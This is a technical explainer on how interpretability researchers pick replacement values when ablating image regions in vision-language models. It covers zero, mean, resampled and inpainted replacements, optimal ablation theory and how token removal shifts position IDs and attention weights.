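# Replacement values for ablated visual tokens in vision-language models

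## How an image becomes tokens and where a region can be removed

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and produces text, such as an answer to a question about the image. Open models usually connect a vision encoder to a large language model. The vision encoder turns small patches of the image into feature vectors, and the language model predicts text one token at a time. A token is a unit of input that the model handles as a single vector. Visual tokens are the vectors in the language model's input that represent patches of the image.

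Researchers use ablation to find out which part of an image an answer depended on. They remove part of the input or of the computation and measure how the output changes. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) groups together a large family of explanation methods that measure a feature's influence by the impact of removing it. Unless researchers shorten the input or cut connections, they must put a replacement value where the region was, because a neural network has no setting for "absent". A common choice is zero, which *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) writes as $F(x_S) = f(x_S, 0)$, where the model $f$ runs on the remaining features $x_S$ with zeros everywhere else.

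### From pixels to visual tokens

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, which is often studied because its design is simple. Its vision encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors, and its language model is Vicuna. A two-layer network called the projector maps the encoder's features into the language model's input space. The first LLaVA, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), used a single matrix for this.

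Suppose a user gives the model a photograph with a dog in the middle and asks, "Is there a dog?" The software first makes the photograph square and resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes cropping the photograph to make it square, while *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) describes padding it. If someone marks the dog's outline on the original photograph, the outline must go through the same step, or it will land on the wrong patches.

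The encoder cuts the square image into 24 rows of 24 patches, each 14 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a vector. It adds a learned vector for the patch's position in the grid, then passes all 576 vectors through its layers. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) reports 24 layers. The output is 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. In the configuration that *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes, the projector turns each one into a vector of 5,120 numbers, the same width as the language model's word vectors. Neither the encoder nor the projector merges vectors, so each patch produces one visual token.

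The visual tokens enter the language model in row order. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, compute the index of a patch's token as $i = rW + c$, where $r$ and $c$ are the patch's row and column, counted from zero, and $W = 24$ is the width of the grid in tokens. A short system prompt comes before the image and the question comes after it. The model then generates its answer.

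Suppose the dog fills a block of 4 by 4 tokens, in rows 10 to 13 and columns 10 to 13. The block covers a 56-by-56-pixel square at the centre of the picture and contains 16 of the 576 tokens, or 2.8%. In the sequence, these tokens form four separate runs, 250–253, 274–277, 298–301 and 322–325, with 20 background tokens between consecutive runs.

### Inside the language model

Vicuna is a transformer, a stack of layers that refine one vector per token; the version with 7 billion parameters has 32 layers. *PatchLens* (2026) defines an activation as the vector at a given layer and token position, and the residual stream as the series of activations at one position, the model's running state for that token. Each layer updates the state by addition. In the notation of Neo and colleagues,

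$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l,$$

where $h_i^l$ is the activation of token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is the output of the layer's attention part and $f_i^l$ that of its feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Because layers add to what is already there, a change to a visual token at the input carries forward into every later layer.

Self-attention moves information between positions. For every token, the layer computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the other tokens, converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and gives the token the weighted average of the values. A causal mask prevents tokens from drawing on later ones by setting those scores to minus infinity, which makes the weights zero. Because the question comes after the image, it cannot alter the visual tokens, so the model must select the information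 it needs for that question at later positions. Visual tokens that follow the dog's tokens in row order can also draw on them, so information about the dog keeps spreading after the image has entered the language model.

Attention scores computed from content alone would ignore order. Each token therefore has a position ID, and in LLaVA-1.5 the IDs count along the sequence: a token's right-hand neighbour is 1 away and the token directly below it is 24 away. Rotary position embedding, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, proposed, brings these IDs into attention by rotating queries and keys. The rotation acts on pairs of coordinates, each pair turning by an angle equal to the position ID times a fixed frequency. *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026) states the result for a query $q$ at position $m$ and a key $k$ at position $n$:

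$$(R_m q)^\top (R_n k) = q^\top R_{n-m}\, k.$$

The score depends on the two positions only through their distance $n - m$. The attention layers apply the rotation, so the visual token itself is unrotated. A replacement vector put into the dog's slot therefore gets that slot's position.

### Tiles, merged tokens and variable resolution

Newer models map the same dog to tokens differently. InternVL-3.5 (Wang, Gao and colleagues, *InternVL3.5*, 2025) cuts a large image into tiles of 448 by 448 pixels and encodes each tile separately. The number of tiles depends on the size and shape of the image. An earlier InternVL model used up to 12 tiles in training and 40 in testing (*How Far Are We to GPT-4V?*, 2024); Schaumlöffel and colleagues capped the number at six to save computation. InternVL-3.5 also encodes a 448-pixel thumbnail of the whole image. After encoding, it merges each block of 2 by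 2 vectors into one, reducing each tile from 1,024 visual tokens to 256, in a 16 by 16 grid.

If a larger copy of the dog photograph is split into a 2 by 2 grid of tiles, the tile borders run through the middle of the dog. Schaumlöffel and colleagues count a token as part of an object when the object's mask overlaps it by at least one pixel. By that rule, the dog touches 9 tokens in each of the four tiles and 16 in the thumbnail, for a total of 52 out of 1,280. An ablation that covers only the tiles leaves the whole dog in the thumbnail, at lower resolution.

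Qwen2.5-VL uses one view of the image, which can vary in size. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), it resizes height and width to multiples of 28 pixels, cuts the image into 14-pixel patches and merges each 2 by 2 block of patches into one token. At 336 by 336 pixels, the photograph becomes a 12 by 12 grid of tokens, and the dog fills exactly 2 by 2 of them. If the dog were one patch further to the right, it would touch three columns of tokens, and the outer two would be half background. The token count grows with the image. *VTCBench* (2025) gives 1,024 tokens for an image of 896 by 896 pixels, compared with 784 in the later Qwen3-VL, whose patches are 16 pixels wide. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) notes that Qwen3-VL keeps the variable resolution and the 2 by 2 merging.

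*Qwen2-VL* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) gives each token three position IDs instead of one, for time, height and width. All tokens of a still image share the same time ID, while their height and width IDs follow their row and column in the grid. The first text token after the image takes the highest ID so far plus one, so an image of 12 by 12 tokens advances the position count by 12 instead of 144.

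### Where researchers can intervene

The earliest place to remove a region is the pixels. Researchers blur, blank or repaint the dog and run the whole model on the edited picture. The encoder computes every feature from this picture, so any remaining trace of the dog must come from what the edit left visible, such as a shadow or a blurred outline.

One step later, the patches have become vectors, but the encoder's layers have not yet mixed information between them. At this point researchers can drop the dog's 16 patches or overwrite their vectors. Dropping them avoids giving the encoder an artificial grey or black patch, but it leaves a gap in the grid.

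Researchers can edit visual tokens after the projector produces them and before they enter the language model. Neo and colleagues, Schaumlöffel and colleagues, and *Grounding Isn't Knowing* all replace object tokens at this point.

Inside the language model, researchers intervene on activations and attention links. Schaumlöffel and colleagues set the output of selected attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer, to zero. In another experiment, they copied a head's activations from a run on the original image into a run on a version without the object. Attention blocking, also called attention knockout, keeps every token in the sequence but sets the attention mask to minus infinity for chosen pairs of tokens. For example, it can prevent the last token of the question from attending to the dog's tokens.

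Editing a region's pixels and editing its tokens test different things, because the encoder mixes information between patches before the projector receives them. CLIP's encoder has no causal mask, so over 24 layers every patch can take in information from every other. Neo and colleagues found signs of this mixing when they asked LLaVA-1.5 yes/no questions about small objects. Replacing the object's own tokens, 12.6 on average, made 15% of the correct answers wrong. Also replacing the ring of adjacent tokens, for an average of 33.4 in total, raised the figure to 51%. Some of that rise may come from losing the object's surroundings or from masks that missed its edge. The number of edited tokens does not explain the rise, since replacing 40 random tokens made no answers wrong.

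Editing the dog's 16 tokens after the projector measures how much the language model's answer depends on the vectors at those positions when the other 560 tokens still come from an image containing the dog. If the model still answers "Yes", it may be using information about the dog in neighbouring tokens. Editing the pixels measures how the answer changes when the encoder never receives the dog's pixels. This can change all 576 tokens, including those for unedited background.

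The other designs limit the mixing differently. InternVL-3.5 encodes its tiles separately, so a dog that fits inside one tile does not affect the tokens from the others, although it still appears in the thumbnail. In Qwen2.5-VL, most encoder layers restrict attention to windows of 8 by 8 patches, but four of the 32 layers, including the last, attend across the whole image.

### Replacement values

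| Name | Where it applies | What takes the region's place |
|---|---|---|
| Token removal | Patches, visual tokens | Nothing; the sequence becomes shorter |
| Attention blocking | Attention links | Nothing; the tokens stay, but chosen other tokens cannot read them |
| Zero replacement | Patches, visual tokens, module outputs | A vector of zeros |
| Mean replacement | Visual tokens, activations | An average vector computed over many images |
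| Noise | Pixels, visual tokens, activations | Random numbers, sometimes scaled to resemble real values |
| Resampled replacement | Visual tokens, activations | The corresponding vector from another, randomly chosen input |
| Same-image copy | Visual tokens | The vector of another token in the same image |
| Counterpart activation | Activations | The activation from a run on a matched image, with or without the object |
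| Blur | Pixels | The region's own pixels, smoothed with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) average |
| Blank | Pixels | One uniform colour, such as black or grey |
| Inpainting | Pixels | New background that an image-generating model paints in |

Mean replacement can use a single mean for all positions or a separate mean for each. Neo and colleagues averaged all visual tokens from 50,000 photographs, so every ablated position received the same vector. They preferred the mean to keep the replacement's length close to that of real visual tokens, which are typically much longer vectors than text tokens. Blur may leave the object in place, and *Explaining by Removing* points out that it fails on large, smooth objects such as mountains. Resampled replacement and inpainting both supply realistic content, but a resampled vector may put a piece of a kitchen on a lawn because only inpainting fits the new content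 to the rest of the picture.

### From a changed answer to an importance score

The usual score compares the probability of the answer before and after the ablation. Write $x$ for the image, $q$ for the question, $y$ for the answer "Yes", and $x_{R \leftarrow v}$ for the image with region $R$ replaced by the value $v$. The importance of the region is then

$$S(R, v) = \log p(y \mid x, q) - \log p(y \mid x_{R \leftarrow v}, q).$$

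Suppose LLaVA-1.5 gives "Yes" a probability of 0.90 on the intact photograph and 0.30 when an average vector replaces each of the dog's 16 tokens. The score is $\ln 0.90 - \ln 0.30$, or about 1.10. A score of zero means the ablation made no difference, and a negative score means it made "Yes" more likely. If replacing the same 16 tokens with zeros lowered the probability only to 0.60, the score would be about 0.41, so the score depends on both the region and the replacement value. It combines information loss, the effect of removing the original tokens' information about the dog, with spoofing, the effect of misleading or abnormal signals in the replacement.

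To draw a heatmap, researchers repeat the calculation for each region of the image. Dividing the LLaVA-1.5 grid into blocks of 4 by 4 tokens gives 36 regions, so the heatmap requires 36 runs of the model in addition to the original one. Scores for 16 randomly chosen tokens provide a baseline.

Many studies count changed answers instead, as Neo and colleagues did. The count is easy to read but coarser. It misses a fall in the probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.55, which gives a score of 0.49 but leaves the answer unchanged. When an answer has several tokens, such as the coordinates of a box around the dog, its log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. Schaumlöffel and colleagues used perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, and left out brackets and other fixed characters that the model predicts with near certainty whatever the image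 contains.

The question "Is there a dog?" is convenient because a single token decides the answer, but models tend to answer "Yes" to questions of this form. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues painted objects out of photographs and asked whether they were there, their three models still reported the missing object in 56% to 70% of cases, compared with 27% to 45% when asked to list everything in the image. A low score can therefore mean that the model would have answered "Yes" without any dog. To guard against this, Neo and colleagues and Schaumlöffel and colleagues kept only photographs in which the model identified the object in the original but not after it was covered, with noise in the first study and inpainting in the second.

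## What an ablation score measures in theory

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) presents a theory of which replacement value $v$ to use in a score such as $S(R, v)$. Li and Janson developed it for internal components of language models, such as attention heads, but the definitions also fit a block of visual tokens. In their view, a measure of a component's importance should reflect how well the model could have done on a task without it.

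### The ablation loss gap

Let $M(x)$ be the model's output for input $x$, a probability distribution over the next token. Let $C$ be the component under study, such as the 16 visual tokens at the dog's positions, and $C(x)$ its value on input $x$. Write $M_C(x, a)$ for the output when researchers set the component to $a$ and leave the rest of the model alone. For inputs $X$ drawn from a distribution $D$ and a replacement value $A$, which may be random, the ablation loss gap is

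$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D,\, A}\big[\mathcal{L}(M_C(X, A),\, M(X))\big].$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the ablated output is from the intact one. Li and Janson use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the ablated model gives less probability to the tokens with high probability under the intact model.

The gap compares the ablated model with the intact model, not with the correct answer. If the model wrongly reports a dog in a photograph of a cat, a region counts as important when ablating it changes that wrong answer. This comparison is appropriate for studying what the model relied on. Unlike $S(R, v)$, the gap is an average over many inputs and cannot be negative, because any change to the original output counts as a loss.

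### Information loss and spoofing

An ablation is total if the replacement $A$ is statistically independent of the input $X$, and so carries no information about it. It is partial if $A$ may depend on $X$.

Li and Janson introduced the distinction between information loss, which they call deletion, and spoofing. In spoofing, the replacement may lead the model to treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with the information in the rest of the network and produce activations unlike any that occurred in training.

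They illustrate the difference between information loss and spoofing with a classifier that has two possible inputs, $x$ and $x'$, and depends entirely on one component. With the component intact, the classifier outputs $(1, 0)$ for $x$ and $(0, 1)$ for $x'$. Without the component's information, a sensible output for $x$ would be $(0.5, 0.5)$, which gives a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If researchers instead insert the component's value from $x'$, the output becomes $(0, 1)$ and the loss is infinite. The inserted value is normal, since the model produces it whenever it receives $x'$. Resampled replacement carries the same risk, because replacing a dog's visual token with a real vector from a photograph of a cat can make the model identify a cat there.

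Researchers often worry that a replacement takes the model outside the data it was trained on. Li and Janson reply that almost any edit to an internal component does this, because activations in the same layer nearly determine one another. An unusual combination of activations is harmless if later layers treat the replacement as they would the original.

### Optimal ablation

Every total ablation removes all of the component's information about the input. Li and Janson therefore attribute any difference between two total ablations to spoofing, and choose the constant that does the least damage:

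$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\big[\mathcal{L}(M_C(X, a),\, M(X))\big].$$

The proof that no total ablation gives a smaller gap is short. Let $g(a)$ be the expected loss when the replacement is the constant $a$. By definition, $g(a^*) \le g(a)$ for every $a$. Now take any total ablation, with a possibly random replacement $A$. Because $A$ is independent of $X$, learning that $A = a$ does not change the distribution of inputs, so the expected loss given $A = a$ is simply $g(a)$. Averaging over $A$ gives

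$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_A[g(A)] \ge g(a^*) = \Delta_{\text{opt}},$$

since an average cannot be lower than the minimum. The argument fails for partial ablations, whose replacement can suit each input. In the extreme case, the replacement is the original value and the gap is zero.

The proof works for any loss, including one that counts changed answers. It also gives an upper bound on the optimal gap without any learning. If researchers have tried zeros, the mean and resampled vectors on the same inputs, the optimal gap is at most the smallest of the three gaps. A small average gap under any total replacement therefore shows that the model could do nearly as well without the region's information. A large gap under zeros is much weaker evidence that the model needs that information, because spoofing could account for most of the gap.

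No formula gives $a^*$ for a transformer. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. The mean is optimal if the loss is squared distance and the output depends on the component through a linear map that is independent of the component's value. Transformers are far from linear, so the mean can be a poor choice.

Even the optimal constant may spoof, meaning that it gives later layers false information about the input. If every possible value of a component carries specific information about the input, no neutral value exists. One remedy is to train the model with components randomly switched off, so that zero comes to mean "missing". However, this changes the model under study and tends to spread the same computation over many components.

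### The test in GPT-2 small

Li and Janson tested the method on a name-completion task in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model. In a typical prompt, Mary and John went to the store and Mary gave the apple to someone, and the model should continue with "John". They ablated 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks (the feed-forward parts of the layers) one at a time, for a total of 156 components.

They also used counterfactual replacement, which replaces the component's value with its value on a copy of the prompt that has different names. This is a partial ablation because the copy keeps the rest of the prompt. They consider it perhaps the best earlier estimate of information loss, if well-matched prompts exist.

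| Replacement | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

On this analysis, spoofing accounts for at least 88.9% of the zero gap, 67.0% of the mean gap and 82.3% of the resampled gap for the median component. The true shares could be higher because the optimal gap may also include some spoofing.

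The rank correlations measure how closely each method's ordering of the components matches the ordering from counterfactual values. Zeros produce a noticeably different order, and the optimal constant produces the closest one. A high correlation shows only that two methods agree, not that either is correct, because counterfactual values can spoof too. The average gap for counterfactual values is more than eight times the gap for the optimal constant, but the two gaps are close for the median component, so a minority of components must account for most of the difference.

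The percentages are for attention heads and MLP blocks in a language model. They could be higher or lower for an image region, which covers several positions and has passed some of its information to other tokens.

### Which visual replacements are total

| Replacement | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros, or one fixed colour | Total | The value is the same for every image |
| Dataset mean | Total | The average comes from many other images |
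| Resampled vector | Total | The source image is a random choice |
| Pure noise | Total | The random numbers ignore the image |
| Added noise | Partial | The original value is still in the sum |
| Blur | Partial | The region's coarse content survives |
| Mean or copied token from the same image | Partial | The value comes from the image itself |
| Inpainting | Partial | The new content fits the surroundings |
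| Token removal | Outside the definition | It supplies no value and changes the shape of the input |

Partial replacements differ in what they reveal about the original region. Blurring or adding noise preserves some of its content. Inpainting ideally depends only on the surroundings, which the model also receives, so it reveals nothing further about what the region contained. In statistical terms, ideal inpainting samples the region from its conditional distribution given the rest of the image.

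The model may still have information about the object after a total ablation. Besides the traces in neighbouring tokens, the positions of the ablated tokens can reveal the object. Li and Janson object to one masking method because it selects components to mask based on their values, which makes the ablation depend on the input. By the same reasoning, a dog-shaped group of zero vectors gives the model an outline of a dog. Blocks on a fixed grid avoid this problem because their positions are the same for every image.

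### How the replacement can reverse a ranking

If spoofing raised every region's score by the same amount, the heatmap would still rank the regions correctly. The following invented example assumes that each score is the sum of the effects of information loss and spoofing.

| Region | Information loss | Spoofing with zeros | Score with zeros | Spoofing with the mean | Score with the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
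| A | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Region A contains more of the information that the model needs. It scores higher than region B when the replacement value is the mean (0.35 to 0.30), but lower when it is zero (0.35 to 0.45). The order reverses whenever B's spoofing exceeds A's by more than 0.10, the difference in information loss. The excess is 0.20 with zeros and 0.05 with the mean. A real experiment yields only the scores, so researchers cannot tell how much of each score comes from information loss and how much from spoofing, and the two may not simply add together.

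The LessWrong post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* reports a similar reversal in the language model Gemma-2-2B. It uses 2,000 synthetic sequences to look for the attention head that drives a feature responding to repeated words. Zeroing head 3 reduced the feature's activation by 57%, while zeroing head 2 had almost no effect. Mean replacement raised the activation by 7% for head 3 and by 14% for head 2, the largest effect. The experiment was small and covered only one layer of one model, but in it head 3 appeared to drive the feature under zero ablation and not under mean ablation.

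### Is least damage the right goal?

Optimal ablation concerns performance over a set of inputs, whereas a heatmap describes one image. The proof guarantees the smallest gap only on average, so on a particular photograph zeros or the mean may do less damage than $a^*$. Optimising the replacement separately for each photograph would not help, because the search could rebuild the original tokens and every region would then score zero.

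The score also depends on the choice of images. Suppose every image shows a dog, and the model always answers "Yes" to "Is there a dog?" A constant is independent of the input, so it counts as a total replacement, but one that the language model interprets as "dog" could preserve every answer. The optimal gap would then be close to zero even if the model had relied entirely on the dog in each image. The set must also include images without dogs, so that no single constant preserves every answer.

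Choosing the replacement that does the least damage can also hide evidence that the model used. Li and Janson acknowledge that the best constant may bring in mechanisms that the model was not using before. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because keeping spare mechanisms would waste capacity. Photographs, however, often contain spare evidence. If a photograph shows two dogs and the question is "Is there a dog?", removing either dog leaves the answer at "Yes", so both score near zero. Neither dog was necessary on its own, but the model may still have used one or both.

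Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied compensation of this kind inside four language models that judged statements true or false. They paired each statement with a version of the opposite truth value. Let $m$ be the midpoint of a component's activations on the pair, and $c$ its activation on the partner minus its activation on the original. Setting the activation to $v$ then amounts to a dose

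$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{c},$$

where 1 is the original value, 0 the midpoint and −1 the partner's value. Suppose the activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner. Zeroing it gives the true statement a dose of $2 \times 4 / (-2) = -4$, far beyond a full swap to the false statement's value. Mean replacement lands near zero on average, but it can give a large dose to pairs whose activations differ only slightly.

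Other components responded roughly in proportion to the dose. Of the 81 later directions that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 52 opposed the main signal and 16 supported it. When an ablation weakens the signal, the opposition weakens too, so the output changes by less than the ablated component contributed. Choosing the replacement value that does the least damage does not correct this underestimate.

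*Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) instead looks for replacement values in image classifiers that remove a region's existing effects without creating new ones. Its example is the function $f = w(x_p - 2)(x_q - 3)$ with inputs $x_p = 3$ and $x_q = 4$, which gives an output of $w$. The neutral values are 2 for $x_p$ and 3 for $x_q$, because either makes the product zero. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over all orders of adding the inputs. With the neutral values as replacements, each input has a Shapley value of $w/2$. If both replacements are 1, the Shapley values are $-w$ for $x_p$ and 0 for $x_q$.

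Ren and colleagues then measured how much of the original effect remained, or was matched by new effects, when they masked parts of real images. A lower ratio is better. On handwritten digits, zeros scored 1.17 and the mean 0.30, but on small colour photographs zeros did better, at 0.66 to 0.80. The learned values scored 0.22 and 0.12, unsurprisingly, since the researchers had trained them for a closely related goal. The test used only 20 images from each dataset, but its results don't support treating either zero or the mean as neutral in general.

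*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) uses a stricter standard. It splits the weights of small test networks into simple parts, and treats a part as unimportant for a given input only if ablating it by any amount leaves the output unchanged. The method gives each part an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the part by $g + (1 - g)r$. The output must stay about the same for every combination of values of $r$ between 0 and 1. Optimal ablation requires only one harmless replacement, but here every level of ablation must be harmless, so a lucky choice of value can't make a part look unimportant. If researchers applied this standard to visual tokens by shrinking them towards zero, though, any spoofing along the way would count as importance.

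*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a version in which an adversary searches for damaging combinations of parts to remove. If the adversary can choose a new combination for each input, the test is too strict. Even a sound explanation can fail, because the adversary can remove inactive parts whose noise pushes the output one way and keep those whose noise pushes it the other way. The method therefore makes the adversary use one combination for a whole batch of inputs.

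*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate the components behind a behaviour, tested learned constants in language models. It used each type of replacement to find a circuit, a set of connections that should reproduce the behaviour. On the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, the distance between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's was 0.30 with learned constants, 0.29 with means and 0.03 with counterfactual values, where 0 is best. But the scoring also used counterfactual values, which favours circuits found with them. In a model trained to contain a known circuit, the scores for recovering its connections were 0.77, 0.78 and 0.73 respectively, where 1 is perfect. Learned constants had no clear advantage over means in either test. *MIB* did not learn the constants together with the circuit, as Li and Janson had proposed, because of the computation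 required.

Researchers have compared several fixed replacements in Qwen2.5-VL, but apparently no one has published a learned optimal constant for visual tokens. In a LLaVA-1.5 model with 576 visual tokens of 5,120 numbers each, the constant could be one vector shared by all positions or a separate vector for each position, which would mean learning about 2.9 million numbers instead of 5,120. A shared vector would suit objects that can appear anywhere in the picture, while separate vectors could adapt to what usually appears at each position.

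## Calculated effects on positions, sequence length and activations

Researchers can calculate some effects of a replacement from the model's architecture before running an experiment. Removing tokens shortens the sequence and can change the position IDs of all later tokens. Replacing their vectors doesn't change the sequence length or position IDs, but it introduces new keys and values into every attention layer.

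### Removing tokens and renumbering the rest

Take again the dog that fills rows 10 to 13 and columns 10 to 13 of LLaVA-1.5's 24-by-24 grid. Removing its 16 tokens leaves 560 visual tokens. If the software numbers these consecutively, each one moves forward by the number of dog tokens that came before it. Counted from the first visual token, the IDs change as follows:

| Tokens | Original IDs | New IDs | Shift |
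|---|---|---|---|
| Before the dog | 0–249 | 0–249 | 0 |
| Between its first and second rows | 254–273 | 250–269 | 4 |
| Between its second and third rows | 278–297 | 270–289 | 8 |
| Between its third and fourth rows | 302–321 | 290–309 | 12 |
| After the dog | 326–575 | 310–559 | 16 |
| First token of the question | 576 | 560 | 16 |

The first token of row 14 had ID 336 and now has 320, which was the ID of the token in row 13, column 8. Beside the dog, a token and the one directly below it were 24 positions apart and are now 20 apart. In the intact grid, a token is 20 positions from the one that is one row down and four columns to the left.

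Removing the dog's 16 tokens and renumbering the rest also moves the question 16 positions earlier. Its distance to the 250 tokens after the dog stays the same, but it is 16 positions closer to the 250 tokens before the dog and 4 to 12 positions closer to the 60 in between. These shifts depend on where the removed region lies. Removing a 4-by-4 block from the bottom right corner brings 500 tokens 16 positions closer to the question, while removing one from the top left corner brings no token more than 12 positions closer. A heatmap made by removing blocks and renumbering could therefore show higher values in some parts of the picture even if no block contained useful information.

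Removing 16 scattered tokens is a poor control for this change in spacing, because each row loses only 0.67 tokens on average. Vertical neighbours end up about 23.3 positions apart, compared with 20 beside the dog.

The alternative is to keep the original IDs. *VPRune* (2026), a method for speeding up models by discarding visual tokens, gives the $i$-th remaining token the position

$$p_i = N_{\text{prefix}} + q_i,$$

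where $N_{\text{prefix}}$ is the number of tokens before the image and $q_i$ is the token's original index in the grid. The question starts at $N_{\text{prefix}} + 576$, as before. The sequence still contains only 560 visual tokens, but their numbering has gaps and every distance stays the same. For the other tokens, removal then has exactly the same effect as keeping the dog's tokens and blocking everyone else's attention to them in every layer.

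If researchers drop patches before the encoder's layers, the remaining patches keep their original positions inside the encoder, because CLIP has already added a position vector to each one. The language model then receives 560 visual tokens, and researchers face the same choice of position IDs for them.

The effect of a shift of 16 positions depends on the rotary frequencies. In Vicuna, these range from 1 radian per position to about 0.0001. A shift of 16 rotates the fastest pair of coordinates by 16 radians, or about two and a half full turns, and the slowest by about 0.002 radians. *ID-Align* (2025) notes that Qwen models are less sensitive to changes in position IDs because they use a larger base, the constant that sets the frequencies.

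The calculation does not show whether attention rises or falls, and measurements conflict. *ID-Align* reports that a larger distance between IDs can increase the attention between two tokens. *Layer-Aware Position Embeddings for Visual Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) kept 64 visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5 and found more attention from text to image when IDs were consecutive, which brings the image closer to the text. *Grounding-Aware Token Pruning* (2025) attributes large accuracy losses in locating objects to renumbering.

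### Two-dimensional positions in Qwen models

Qwen2.5-VL represents the same photograph as a 12-by-12 grid of tokens, and the dog fills the four cells in rows 5 and 6 of columns 5 and 6. The model's rotary position encoding assigns each pair of coordinates it rotates to time, height or width. *Where and How to Prune* (2026) shows that attention then depends on the differences in position along these three axes.

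The position IDs come from the height and width of the grid, but the 140 tokens left after removing the dog do not form a full rectangle. The simplest solution is to calculate IDs for all 144 tokens and then discard the four for the dog. The distances between the remaining tokens stay the same, and the question still starts at the highest ID plus one.

*HERMES* (2026), a method for processing long videos with Qwen2.5-VL, recomputes the IDs instead. On each axis, it lists the coordinates that still occur and replaces each one with its rank in the list. Removing the dog changes no IDs, because every row and column still has ten or more tokens. If researchers removed rows 5 and 6 entirely, row 7 would become row 5, and its distance from row 4 would fall from 3 to 1. The question would keep its ID, because the width coordinates would still run up to 11.

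When the removal happens partway through processing, the model may already have stored rotated keys. *HERMES* corrects these keys to match the new coordinates.

### Attention weights after a replacement

Suppose a query can attend to three tokens. Their logits, the scores before the softmax turns them into weights, are 2 for the dog, 1 for some grass and 0 for the sky. The weight of token $i$ is

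$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

where $s_i$ is its logit. The dog gets $7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1)$, or 0.67. If the logits of the grass and sky stay fixed, the replacements give these weights:

| In the dog's place | Its weight | Grass | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original token | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Nothing (token removal) | – | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Zero key, logit 0 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
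| Mean vector, assumed logit 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

The grass gets 2.72 times the weight of the sky whichever method is used, because each method changes only the denominator they share. Removal triples both weights, a zero key multiplies them by 2.4, and the mean vector multiplies them by 1.7.

The attention weights multiply the tokens' values. A zero token has a value of zero, so it adds nothing, but its key still receives 21% of the weight. The output therefore points in the same direction as after removal but is 21% shorter. The mean vector adds its own value with a weight of 0.42, which can change the output's direction as well as its length.

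Gong (2026) points out in *From Attention Masks to Inert Zero-Vector Tokens* that a zero key, whose logit is 0, still adds $e^0 = 1$ to the softmax denominator, so its effect depends on the size of the other terms. Suppose a query attends to 560 background tokens and 16 zero keys. The zero keys get 2.8% of the weight if every background logit is 0, 36% if each is −3, and 0.1% if each is 3. Zeroing the same region can therefore disturb one attention head severely and leave another almost unchanged.

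With random noise, the effect also depends on chance. If the logits of 16 noise tokens are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the largest will typically be around 3.5. That token would get more than four times the attention weight of a dog token with a logit of 2. Researchers who use noise need to average over several noise samples, because any one sample may attract a lot of attention by chance.

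### A zeroed token in the first layer

Vicuna and Qwen2.5 normalise each token before attention and again before the feed-forward part. Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Bias*, give the formula for the method used, RMSNorm:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{D}\lVert x \rVert^2 + \epsilon}} \odot g.$$

Here $D$ is the number of coordinates, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $g$ is a learned scale for each coordinate. A zero vector stays zero.

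The layer then computes the query, key and value as linear maps of the normalised vector. Without bias terms, all three are zero, and rotating them changes nothing. The zeroed slot's value therefore adds nothing to the outputs of tokens that attend to it in this layer. But the slot's own query gives a logit of 0 with every visible key, so its attention is spread evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, and its output is the average of their values.

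Suppose 35 text tokens come before the image. The dog's first token then averages 285 real values and its own zero. Its right-hand neighbour averages the same 285 values and two zeros, so its vector points in the same direction but is 0.3% shorter. The last of the dog's tokens averages 345 real values and 16 zeros. The layer adds these averages to the empty slots, and the feed-forward part normalises them to the usual size. By the second layer, the 16 slots contain near-copies of one summary of the prompt and the upper part of the photograph, and later tokens can attend to that summary.

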